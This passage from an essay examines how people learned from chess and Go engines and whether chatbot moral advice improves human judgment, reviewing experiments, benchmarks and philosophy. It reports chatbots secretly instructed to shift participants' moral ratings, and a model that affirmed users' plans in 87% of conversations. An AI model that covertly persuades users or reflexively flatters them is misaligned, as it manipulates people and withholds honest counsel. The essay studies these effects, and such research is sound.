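Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the chosen and rejected sequences, respectively. Keeping the total small pushes most weights to zero, so each concept depends on relatively few numbers. If AlphaZero chose a sequence because it avoided something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

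This produced many concepts. To find the ones that could be taught, the researchers first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, then tested that version on new positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

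In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster moved his bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where a black pawn could attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour tempts Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the defence of Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

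Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, which nobody named or explained. He then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two.

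These numbers are too small to settle much, and the study had no control group of grandmasters who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set may have been easier by chance. The first set may also have taught the players simply to look for strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and they call the study a proof of concept. A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the program, not success against opponents. If the improvement is real, though, world-class players can learn an unfamiliar idea from a handful of worked examples, far fewer than Karlsson had in mind when he suggested that Go players learned by seeing masses of superhuman play.

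### Help at the press of a button

The grandmasters had to attempt each puzzle before they saw the answer, whereas most people who use an engine at home can see it whenever they like. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested the effect of this difference in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), a 12-week experiment with chess club members. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn bonuses of up to $150.

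In the experiment described on the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played training games against an engine set to their own level. At important moments, the program alerted players that there was an optimal move without showing it. After the player moved, the program either confirmed that she had found the optimal move or showed and explained it. Half the players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

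Players with the on-demand AI button did better during training than players without it. But in tests that everyone took without AI, players with the button improved by 30% and players without it by 64%, Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the gap remained in tests some weeks after the training ended.

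The damage came from asking for help with positions that were hard for a player but within her ability. Asking for help with trivial positions, or with ones far beyond her, made little difference. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made their successes feel less like their own. Playing fewer games can explain only part of the result, because if learning had been proportional to the number of games, the improvement would have fallen from 64% to about 49%, not 30%.

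The players understood what was happening. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Yet they pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. Stronger players were no better at resisting it than weaker ones. The button hindered learning less among players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the experiment, but it still hindered them. When the researchers asked players who had the button what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% said training with no tips, the most common answer.

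This is the best evidence from either game on how the form of help affects learning, because players were randomly assigned to groups that differed only in the button. It does not show that engines are bad for learners. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club players outside the study, although those players were not a randomly chosen comparison group. The program also told the more successful group the best move, but only after they had tried to find it. An advisor that gives answers could likewise ask for the user's own verdict first.

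Bastani suggests making players wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how many they can request. The experiment tested neither idea, and a player who knows the answer will appear in 30 seconds may just wait for it.

### Playing with an engine at hand

Some tournaments let players consult an engine throughout the game, a format called centaur chess. In engine chess, the programs play on their own, but people choose them and adjust their settings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared how the same 112 people did in these two formats and in ordinary chess.

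In ordinary chess, a rating about 183 points higher raised a player's chance of winning by roughly 22 percentage points and cut the chance of losing by 16. In centaur chess, the player's own rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a tiny effect on avoiding defeat. It had no clear effect in engine chess either, though that analysis included only 122 games.

Some people were still consistently better than others at playing with engines. Krakowski and colleagues found that this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to how well a person played alone. They attribute the skill to other abilities, such as selecting and tuning the programs.

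The ratings help explain why chess skill mattered so little. The players averaged a little over 1,800 and their engines 3,155. If the two rating scales were equivalent, which they only roughly are, a typical player would manage about one draw in 1,200 games against her own engine. When her choice of move differs from the engine's, she should almost always play the engine's. The result may not apply to grandmasters, who could have more to add, or to fields in which the machine's lead is smaller. But it is a reason not to judge people's ability by what they produce with AI. A mediocre chess player can enter a centaur tournament and play superb moves without having improved at chess.

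### More accurate play and more similar results

Engines make games more accurate while people are using them. Compared with ordinary chess, players in centaur games made 84% fewer unusually bad moves, as judged by Stockfish. They also made 58% fewer unusually good ones. Results became more alike as well:

| Format | Games drawn | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 39% | 80 |
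| Centaur chess | 54% | 100 |
| Engine chess | 77% | 140 |

Krakowski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that engines remove differences in performance. When both sides avoid serious mistakes, neither can easily win.

Players' accuracy in games without a machine improved much less. Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to chess computers reduced the average centipawn loss across all games by 0.36, a change too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But their data end in 2000, and home computers played below grandmaster level for most of that period, so the figure is weak evidence about players who grew up with today's engines.

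Gaessler and Piezunka also argue that the machines narrowed the gap in strength between players, because weaker players gained most. Between 1980 and 1988 the standard deviation of ratings, which measures their spread, grew by 7.1 points among Western players and 14.8 among Soviet players. The machines may therefore have slowed the growth of inequality, but they did not reverse it.

Players of equal strength can have very different styles, and any opening can lead to a draw. Schut and colleagues come closer to measuring style. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games into AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent patterns each set produced. In one late layer of the network, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the grandmasters' games 7,857, although the two sets of positions were about equally varied. This suggests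 that grandmasters had not absorbed everything in AlphaZero's play. But a network trained on its own games may register more detail in them, and the count does not show whether grandmasters have become more like one another. The corner patterns that Choi and colleagues counted in Go are much better evidence that engines can make players more alike.

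## Whether moral judgment has what made learning from Go programs possible

Go and chess players had five advantages when they learned from engines. They agreed that the goal was to win. An engine could score every move. They knew the engine was better because it beat the best humans. They played their matches without it, so they had to remember what they had learned. And they faced opponents who could punish them for copying a move without understanding it.

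These conditions do not guarantee learning. The chess club players who could reveal the best move at any time improved less than half as much as the others, though they had the same engine and took the same tests without it. But without these conditions, it is hard to see how players could have improved so quickly or how researchers could have detected the improvement.

| Condition | Go and chess | Moral judgment |
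|---|---|---|
| An agreed goal | Winning | People agree on many clear wrongs, but not on which values come first |
| A score for every move | The engine's estimate of the chance of winning | No score for a verdict, though people can check some of the facts and forecasts behind it |
| An advisor known to be better | Engines beat the world's best players | No contest that an advisor could win |
| Matches without the advisor | Tournament rules forbid engines | Some decisions leave no time to ask, but no rule forbids asking |
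| A rival who punishes copying | Opponents leave the memorized line | Some people ask for reasons or bring up unexpected facts |

### The conditions in the expense case

Two Go players with opposite styles still agree about who won, but the employee's colleagues might disagree about what would be a good outcome in the case of the expense claims. One wants the money back, another wants the friendship to survive, and a third thinks she should be honest whatever the consequences. But they agree on more than this suggests. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, points out that nearly everyone is aware of the moral presumptions against deceiving or injuring people and in favor of keeping promises. None of the colleagues would call it a success if the clerk lost their job over claims that the friend had padded.

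The lack of a score is a bigger problem. An engine evaluates a move within seconds, and the player can go back and try another. The employee talks to her friend once. If he repays the money and never speaks to her again, she cannot go back and try a gentler approach to see whether it would have worked. She would also have to decide whether the repayment justified losing the friendship, which is another moral judgment.

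People sometimes have to make moral judgments without an AI advisor, as Go players do in tournaments. Someone whose client asks them in a meeting to backdate an invoice, for example, has to answer alone. But tournaments keep a record of every game, and nobody has recorded how people handled such requests before and after they started using chatbots. Researchers therefore cannot study moral judgment the way they studied professional Go through its archives.

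Her friend could act as the rival. Suppose she has memorized the chatbot's advice to speak to him first and set a deadline, and he replies that their former manager approved the meals, which the advice does not cover. If she never understood why the claims seemed wrong, she will not know whether the permission makes them right. But unlike a chess opponent, he can also win with a bad argument or by sulking. And if she decides to keep quiet, she may meet no opposition at all, because the clerk will not know there was anything to object to.

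### The objection that ethics has no win rate

A chess engine can recommend a move that looks like a mistake and then show that it was right by winning. Grandmasters had good reason to study AlphaZero's seemingly pointless bishop detour, because AlphaZero wins its games. A chatbot might tell the employee that she owes nobody anything over the expense claims, but does wrong every day by keeping savings that she could give to the poor. This could be a moral insight or a blunder, and there is no game result to show which. The fact that the advice looks mistaken doesn't settle the question either, since early opponents of slavery looked mistaken to many of their contemporaries, as did plenty of people who really were mistaken.

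If no score separates better moral verdicts from worse ones, nobody can show that a user's judgment has improved or recognize a superhuman moral advisor. Any test of moral judgment needs an answer key, and whoever writes the key has to use their own moral judgment. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), philosophers known as error theorists hold that all moral statements are false, typically because they presuppose objective moral properties that do not exist. If error theorists are right, an advisor has no moral truths to find.

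Even philosophers who believe in moral truths have trouble with the idea of moral expertise. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* observes that people trust technical experts because they assume someone could check the experts' claims against independent evidence. Cholbi argues that a moral expert must know the correct moral theory and draw on it when giving advice. If so, the employee has to find an advisor who knows the correct theory, and she is poorly placed to do that because she needs help with morality herself.

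McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) raised a related puzzle. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and relying on those people should seem as normal as relying on a geographer, but it seems suspicious. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes this suspicion to the oddity, on any subject, of deferring to someone no better placed to know than oneself. This explanation allows for moral truth and even moral experts, but it means that an AI advisor would have to show that it is better placed to know than the user.

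### The parts of a judgment that people can check

An advisor can show this for some parts of a judgment. In one example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, John asks his friend Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar. In another, he asks her what grade a disruptive student's paper deserves, because he fears his irritation will make him harsh. Neither request seems suspicious, since he relies on her only for facts or for an unbiased application of principles they share. His deference looks strange only when he slaps a colleague and defends it solely by saying that Stephanie told him it was permissible.

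The employee has little reason to distrust much of the help she needs, because she can check it. She can look up the rule on client meals in the staff handbook. She can test whether the advice is consistent by asking the same question about a colleague she dislikes instead of her friend.

She can also check forecasts. Suppose the advisor gives an 80% chance that her friend will repay the money within a week if she talks to him privately. A standard measure of forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and what happened:

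Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if he repays and 0 if he doesn't, so the forecast scores 0.04 if he repays and 0.64 if he doesn't, and lower is better. One forecast proves little, but with several hundred, about who will apologize, lose a job or feel betrayed, an advisor could show that it predicts the effects of people's choices better than they do. This would be something like a win rate for one part of moral judgment. It would cover only the options people chose, and it would not measure how much an apology is worth. Accurate forecasts would also be just as useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her friend.

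### Three standards for the verdict

To judge how well someone weighs reasons, philosophers have proposed standards that do not need an answer key.

One such standard is reflective equilibrium. The employee believes that rules should apply to everyone, but also that she should not report a friend over a small sum. These beliefs conflict, so she revises the second and decides that she owes a friend a warning but not silence. Her views now fit together better, and an observer could verify this without sharing them. But she could also have removed the conflict by deciding that rules are for people she doesn't like, and the standard would not detect that this view is callous, because it tests only whether her beliefs fit together.

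Another standard is the verdict she would endorse after more thought. The night she was angry, she wanted to email the manager at once, but by morning she had changed her mind. Researchers could measure how often people stand by their decisions a month later, after they have calmed down and heard from everyone involved. But if the friend has repaid the money by then, she may approve of her decision only because it turned out well. Her later view will also come partly from the chatbot if she spent the month discussing the decision with the same one. In a fair test, researchers would ask for her second verdict without the AI and before she knows the outcome.

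The third standard is agreement between people with different moral priorities. Three people who care most about loyalty, rules and consequences respectively could all accept that she should talk to her friend first and that the clerk should not take the blame. Similarly, Go engines that learned only from playing themselves arrived at the main openings that people had developed over centuries. That agreement was impressive because the engines had reached it independently. Moral advisors trained on much the same text are far less independent, as were the many nineteenth-century thinkers who agreed about the role of women. The three people also disagree about what she should do if her friend refuses to pay, which is the question she most needs help with.

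These standards are better at identifying poor judgments than at ranking good ones. They could show that an advisor judges better than a tired, angry employee who has forgotten about the clerk, but I do not see how they could show the same for a thoughtful person who has considered the same facts and disagrees with the advisor.

### How well models notice what matters

Tests of language models have the same problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarizes three difficulties from a roadmap by Haas and colleagues. A model may reproduce patterns from its training text instead of reasoning. A moral judgment depends on many considerations, some of them not moral. And a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints without holding any of them.

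To reduce the first difficulty, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) wrote new scenarios for *Discerning What Matters*. They first gave six models 12 published dilemmas and asked 590 people to compare the models' answers with those of ordinary people. No model did worse than the ordinary people on any of five skills, such as spotting what mattered and weighing it. They then repeated the test with 12 unpublished scenarios that buried the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones, and added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models did worse than ordinary people at spotting what mattered.

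The researchers turned the raters' choices into ratings that work like Elo ratings in chess. The weakest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the equivalent of about 60 Elo points below ordinary people, so raters would prefer its answer to an ordinary person's about 41% of the time. Unlike chess ratings, which come from wins, these ratings come from the opinions of people recruited online. The philosophers did no better than ordinary people, which may mean that philosophical training does not help, or that the raters did not recognize when it did. The comparison also favored the humans, because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario, and all six models it tested are now out of date.

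Members of the same group found better results with eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 1,000 cases and added distractions such as emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. They compared the moral features each model listed with and without the distraction. The lists' similarity scores averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, where 1 means the same meaning, compared with about 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. Distraction often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. The researchers acknowledge that a model that gave the same vague list for every case would also score well, so stability alone does not show that a model notices the right things.

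Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, also reach an optimistic conclusion by reanalyzing the benchmark *MoReBench* (2025). For each dilemma, a philosopher had written a checklist of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover. Models wrote free-form analyses, which an automated judge scored against the checklists. Even strong models covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. Zhu and Lazar object that a good analysis need not include everything its writer knows, so they had models write their own checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4's 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6%.

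They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score of 13 models' free-form analyses rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The checklists are good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a clearly described case, but the higher scores are weaker evidence that models reason well about those considerations. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites, which raised its own score by almost 20 points. Gemma 3 4B, a tiny model, scored 89.0 on the revised test, about one point behind Claude Opus 4.6. A test that barely separates these two models could not identify an advisor that is better than thoughtful people. No philosophers wrote free-form analyses for comparison, so Zhu and Lazar accept that the original scores could be above or below human level.

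Models may also be good at finding options that people miss, such as offering to help the friend correct his claims. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) used criteria from three moral theories to score alternatives that people and models proposed to the two choices in a dilemma. People's proposals averaged 74.5 out of 100, and GPT-5's averaged 89.2. These scores also depend on the choice of criteria.

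### Verdicts that change with the wording

The employee could describe her problem in the first person or as a story about someone else. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether this changes a model's judgment, using 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one model rewrite each dilemma without changing the conflict, then asked four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5) who was at fault.

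Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers asked the same question again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3%. Verdicts that blamed the other person were stable, while more than half of the verdicts that blamed nobody changed under some kind of rewriting.

The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. The models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict and then an explanation, but in only 9.2% when given the story without a request for judgment. The second figure is approximate because another model had to sort the free-form replies into categories, a task on which two human annotators agreed only 66% of the time. But most people who confide in a chatbot write something closer to the bare story, so the models may judge them much more gently than researchers' usual tests suggest.

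The four models are out of date. The researchers also tested models that reason at length before answering, and 19.4% of those models' verdicts still changed when the question was asked differently. These were early reasoning models, so newer ones may do better.

Researchers can test consistency without an answer key. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recommends tests of this kind because a key based on human answers does not work well where people hold different values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of five models by showing them pairs of wrongs, such as an act of disloyalty and a physical injury, and asking which was worse. If a model judges A worse than B and B worse than C, it should also judge A worse than C, because otherwise no ranking can explain its choices.

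Each test had seven wrongs and so 21 pairs. A model passed if there was a ranking such that

P(model judges x worse than y) ≥ λ, for every pair in which x ranks above y

With λ at 0.5, a test passed if the model leaned the right way on every pair, and 36 of 60 did. With λ at 0.9, only 8 passed. A model choosing at random would pass at 0.5 about 0.24% of the time (7!/2²¹), so the first result is better than it looks. But swapping which wrong came first changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. For one set of seven wrongs, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst in one order and second from last in the other.

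GPT-5.2 did best, passing 10 of its 12 tests at the lower threshold and 6 at the higher. All five models had to answer with a single digit and no reasoning, which is not how people normally use them. Human judgments also shift with the order of the options, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether models' judgments shift more.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to share a sensible ranking that put physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these four, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. A model's average answers can therefore look principled even when its advice to one user depends on incidental wording.

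### Two patients, one kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues studied what models do when reasonable people disagree. They gave cases from earlier studies of human participants to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. In each case, two patients needed the same kidney, and the decision-maker knew a few facts about each, such as age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Newer models have since replaced all nine.

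Models and people nearly always agreed when one patient was better placed in every respect, but when the considerations conflicted, models often chose based on only one. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking. People usually favored the younger patient too, but some of their choices changed when that patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

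The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People often chose it, at broadly similar rates across cases, while models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". Hosseini suggests in a Penn State report on the study (Fetzer 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*) that people may express indecision because they do not want to accept agency. If so, people sometimes chose the coin to avoid a hard choice, and the models' decisiveness is not always a fault. Multiple-choice tests may also make models look more decisive than they are in conversation. The models Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested gave no verdict on 21% of dilemmas when not asked for one.

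Still, an advisor should be able to tell its user that a decision is close. A Go engine does this when it shows two moves with almost the same chance of winning. Dickerson and colleagues tried to teach four smaller models to express indecision by training them on 3,960 human decisions, including some in which the participant had chosen to flip a coin. The models began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the participant had picked an option. They also failed to choose the coin in more than three quarters of the cases where the participant had flipped it.

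## Whether people weigh AI moral advice or defer to it

Chatbots often give a firm verdict where a person might prefer to flip a coin, so it matters how users treat that verdict. The employee may weigh the advice to speak to her friend this week, or defer to it. In most experiments, researchers cannot tell which happened, because they see only that a participant's opinion has moved towards the advice.

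In 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran an early experiment of this kind, in which participants read ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, then gave their own judgment. Most people who read advice to sacrifice the one person agreed with it, and only a minority of those who read the opposite advice disagreed, according to a summary by Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* The advice clearly had an effect, but participants read a fixed text about a choice that almost nobody ever faces.

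### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Ethan Landes, who co-wrote the case for "inspiration machines", has since tested how people take advice on everyday dilemmas. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) asked participants to mark what a person should do on a 100-point scale between the selfish and the altruistic option. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

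In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. Some believed it came from ChatGPT and others believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. Participants rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable, but his advice affected their answers no more than ChatGPT's did.

In the second experiment, 490 people first chatted with a program called AdviceAI, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version suggested interpretive dance and potted plants. People trusted this version much less, yet when it later gave sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, they moved towards that advice about as much as people who had used the useful version.

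The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its advice, which was always to choose the selfish option. Some participants saw ordinary reasons, some saw only a restatement of the dilemma, and some saw absurd reasons, which were that laptops might become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favored the higher price. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and ordinary reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it.

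Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. The results also fit another explanation. The advice without reasons still mentioned the extra $100, which is the obvious reason to break the promise. A participant who read "sell it for more" may have decided on reflection that the money mattered more than she had first thought. She would then have weighed a reason, though the advisor did not argue for it. A shift of 7 points out of 100 also means that most people kept most of their original view.

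### A chatbot with instructions to change people's minds

The advice in those experiments was a few sentences long. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied conversations instead. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of these acts with one chatbot and four with another.

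The first chatbot had hidden instructions to try to lower participants' ratings above 5 and raise those below 5. The second chatbot kept to neutral, non-moral conversation. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and the 47 who came back about two weeks later rated them once more.

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter rating (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
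| More lenient rating (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The change seems to have lasted for the two weeks. Teng and colleagues write that it grew stronger, and the average ratings did move slightly further in the chatbot's direction, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation.

People who give an unusually high or low rating one day tend to give a more ordinary one the next time, even if nobody talks to them. The persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so this drift would look like persuasion, which is a weakness in the design. Ratings of the neutral scenarios started near the middle on average, so they would not reveal the drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that pushed some of the high ratings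 higher would have been a more convincing test.

The participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that the participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That is possible, but people can also like someone they know is trying to persuade them. The participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed less consistently than their views on how wrong the act was.

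### Twenty dilemmas with a model that follows one theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two advisors from GPT-4o. One reasoned from duties, such as never deliberately harming an innocent person, and the other from consequences for everyone's well-being. First, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed all 20 with a randomly assigned advisor and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas once more without AI.

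To measure the change, the researchers used a method that separates concern for duties from concern for consequences. In some dilemmas of this type, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two concerns conflict. In others it does not, and both concerns count against it. If C is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the concerns agree, and I is the share she rejects when they conflict, the usual formulas are:

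Concern for consequences: U = C − I

Concern for duties: D = I / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects nine out of ten harmful acts when the concerns agree, and five out of ten when they conflict, has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. If an advisor raised her U to 0.6 without changing her D, she would reject only about three of the ten acts that do more good than harm, but still about nine of the ten that do not.

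Lyu and colleagues found that a consequence-based AI advisor raised people's concern for consequences without reducing their concern for duties, and that a duty-based advisor did the reverse. Right after the conversations, a random person from the consequence-based group had about a 76% chance of showing more concern for consequences than a random person from the duty-based group. Two weeks later, the chance was still about 70%. The chance that a random person from the duty-based group showed more concern for duties than one from the consequence-based group fell from about 74% to 65% over the same period. In a second experiment, such conversations also changed how people evaluated social and political policies.

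People may have kept giving consequence-based answers two weeks later because they had internalized the arguments, as Lyu and colleagues think. But they judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so they may simply have remembered the verdicts. Using new dilemmas in the final round would have helped to show whether they understood why consequences matter. So would asking them to explain their answers, which is close to Hills's test for moral understanding.

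### One machine against six people

People also follow other people, so AI's influence needs to be compared with theirs. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often repeated a group's wrong answer to an easy question. They gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. A control group answered without any influence, as a baseline.

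Participants in one group joined a video call with six others, all working for the researchers. On 12 of the dilemmas, these six gave the same unpopular answer, and the participant had to respond third from last. Two other groups heard the unpopular answers from recordings in a robotic voice, which they believed was an AI. For one of these groups, the recordings added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to a philosophical principle.

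One AI that gave a short argument influenced participants about as much as six people did. On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.12 with the six people, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only verdicts.

Reasons made a large difference here but almost none in Landes and colleagues' experiment. The type of verdict may explain this. Many people can see the point of selling a laptop for more money, so they can accept that advice after a quick check, without an argument. The verdicts in the Russian study went against what most participants thought, and such a verdict may look like a mistake until someone gives a reason for it. If so, people look at the reasons for surprising advice, though a sentence or two may be enough to satisfy them.

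### Advice about real money

All these studies measured what people said about written cases, whereas *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) measured a choice with consequences. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. One group decided alone, one after a live chat with another participant, and one after a chat with ChatGPT-5.5. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether they would be talking to a person or an AI. They gave the model no side to argue and only asked it to stay on topic.

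People rated the AI as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. The AI also wrote more (an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisors), shared more facts about the charity and explained its recommendations more often. Yet average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the AI (£25.80), people who talked to a human advisor (£28.30) and people who received no advice (£30.40).

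The comparison between the AI group and the group without advice is less certain than the other comparisons. The AI may have made people somewhat less generous, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about £10 in the amount given to a rise of about £1. The two kinds of advisor are easier to compare because participants in both groups had named an amount before the chat. After adjusting for those first amounts, the researchers again found no difference in how much the two groups gave. Most people gave roughly what they had planned.

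The conversations help to explain why. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. The model adapted to the person it was talking to. It affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never openly challenged anyone, so it gave most participants no reason to change their plans.

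### Why some advice changed people and some did not

| Study | What the advisor did | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landes and colleagues | Recommended one side | Judge everyday dilemmas | Moved towards the advice unless its reasons were absurd |
| Teng and colleagues | Tried to shift a rating, in secret | Rate how immoral acts were | Moved, and stayed there for two weeks |
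| Lyu and colleagues | Argued from one moral theory | Judge extreme dilemmas | Moved, with some fading |
| Venerina and colleagues | Gave unpopular verdicts | Judge extreme dilemmas | Conformed more when the AI gave reasons |
| Maier and colleagues | Discussed the choice with no set aim | Divide a possible prize | No detectable change |

Unlike the others, the donation study put real money at stake. A participant who gave away £20 more would keep £20 less if she won, whereas changing a rating on a scale has no financial consequence. But real stakes are not enough to make people resist advice. Leib and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that Leib also worked on, in which people who read AI advice encouraging dishonesty lied more to earn money. Human advice had the same effect. Participants could earn more by following that advice, but would have less money if they followed advice to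 be generous, so people may accept advice more readily when it benefits them.

Advice can give people an excuse for selfish behavior. In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, participants could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished selfish behavior less when it followed selfish advice than when there was no advice, and more when it went against advice to be generous. They held people who followed an AI's advice more responsible than people who followed a human's, but punished them equally.

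The advisor's instructions probably explain more of the difference than the stakes do. In the four studies where judgments changed, the researchers chose which side the advisor took. ChatGPT-5.5 was not assigned a side and mostly drifted towards the participant's. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the donation experiment with a model instructed to argue for giving away the full £97. If donations rose, the main reason for the original result would be that the model had not been instructed to change them.

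Another difference is whether people know the advisor's aim, which Teng and colleagues hid. Warning people might not help much. Teng and colleagues cite a study of biased AI writing assistants in which people's attitudes on social issues shifted even after the researchers had warned them about the bias.

Most people who ask a chatbot about their own lives are more like the participants in the donation study than those in the other studies, because the developer has not told the model which verdict to reach. But any tendency that a developer trains into a model, or a company writes into its instructions, works like a mild version of the side that researchers chose for the model in the other studies. An employee whose company chatbot always recommends the compliance office is more like Lyu and colleagues' participants.

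### Why a lasting change is not yet an improvement

Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a higher or lower rating depending on each person's first rating. Two people who rated the same act 3 and 7 would have heard arguments in opposite directions. The direction didn't depend on the act itself, so it would be a coincidence if both people moved closer to the right answer. Lyu and colleagues assigned the moral theory at random, and some participants came to care more about consequences and others more about duties because of the group they were assigned to.

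Some participants may still have improved. Someone who had never thought about the people whom a rule protects might have learned something from the duty-based advisor. But a view that lasts two weeks is not evidence of learning, because prejudices last too. Researchers would need to know whether she could explain her new view, apply it to an unfamiliar case and keep it after hearing the best argument for the other side. The participants heard only one side from their advisor. If they had spent another week with the opposite model, the results would have shown whether they could weigh two good cases or just agreed with the latest one.

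### Giving up "I don't know"

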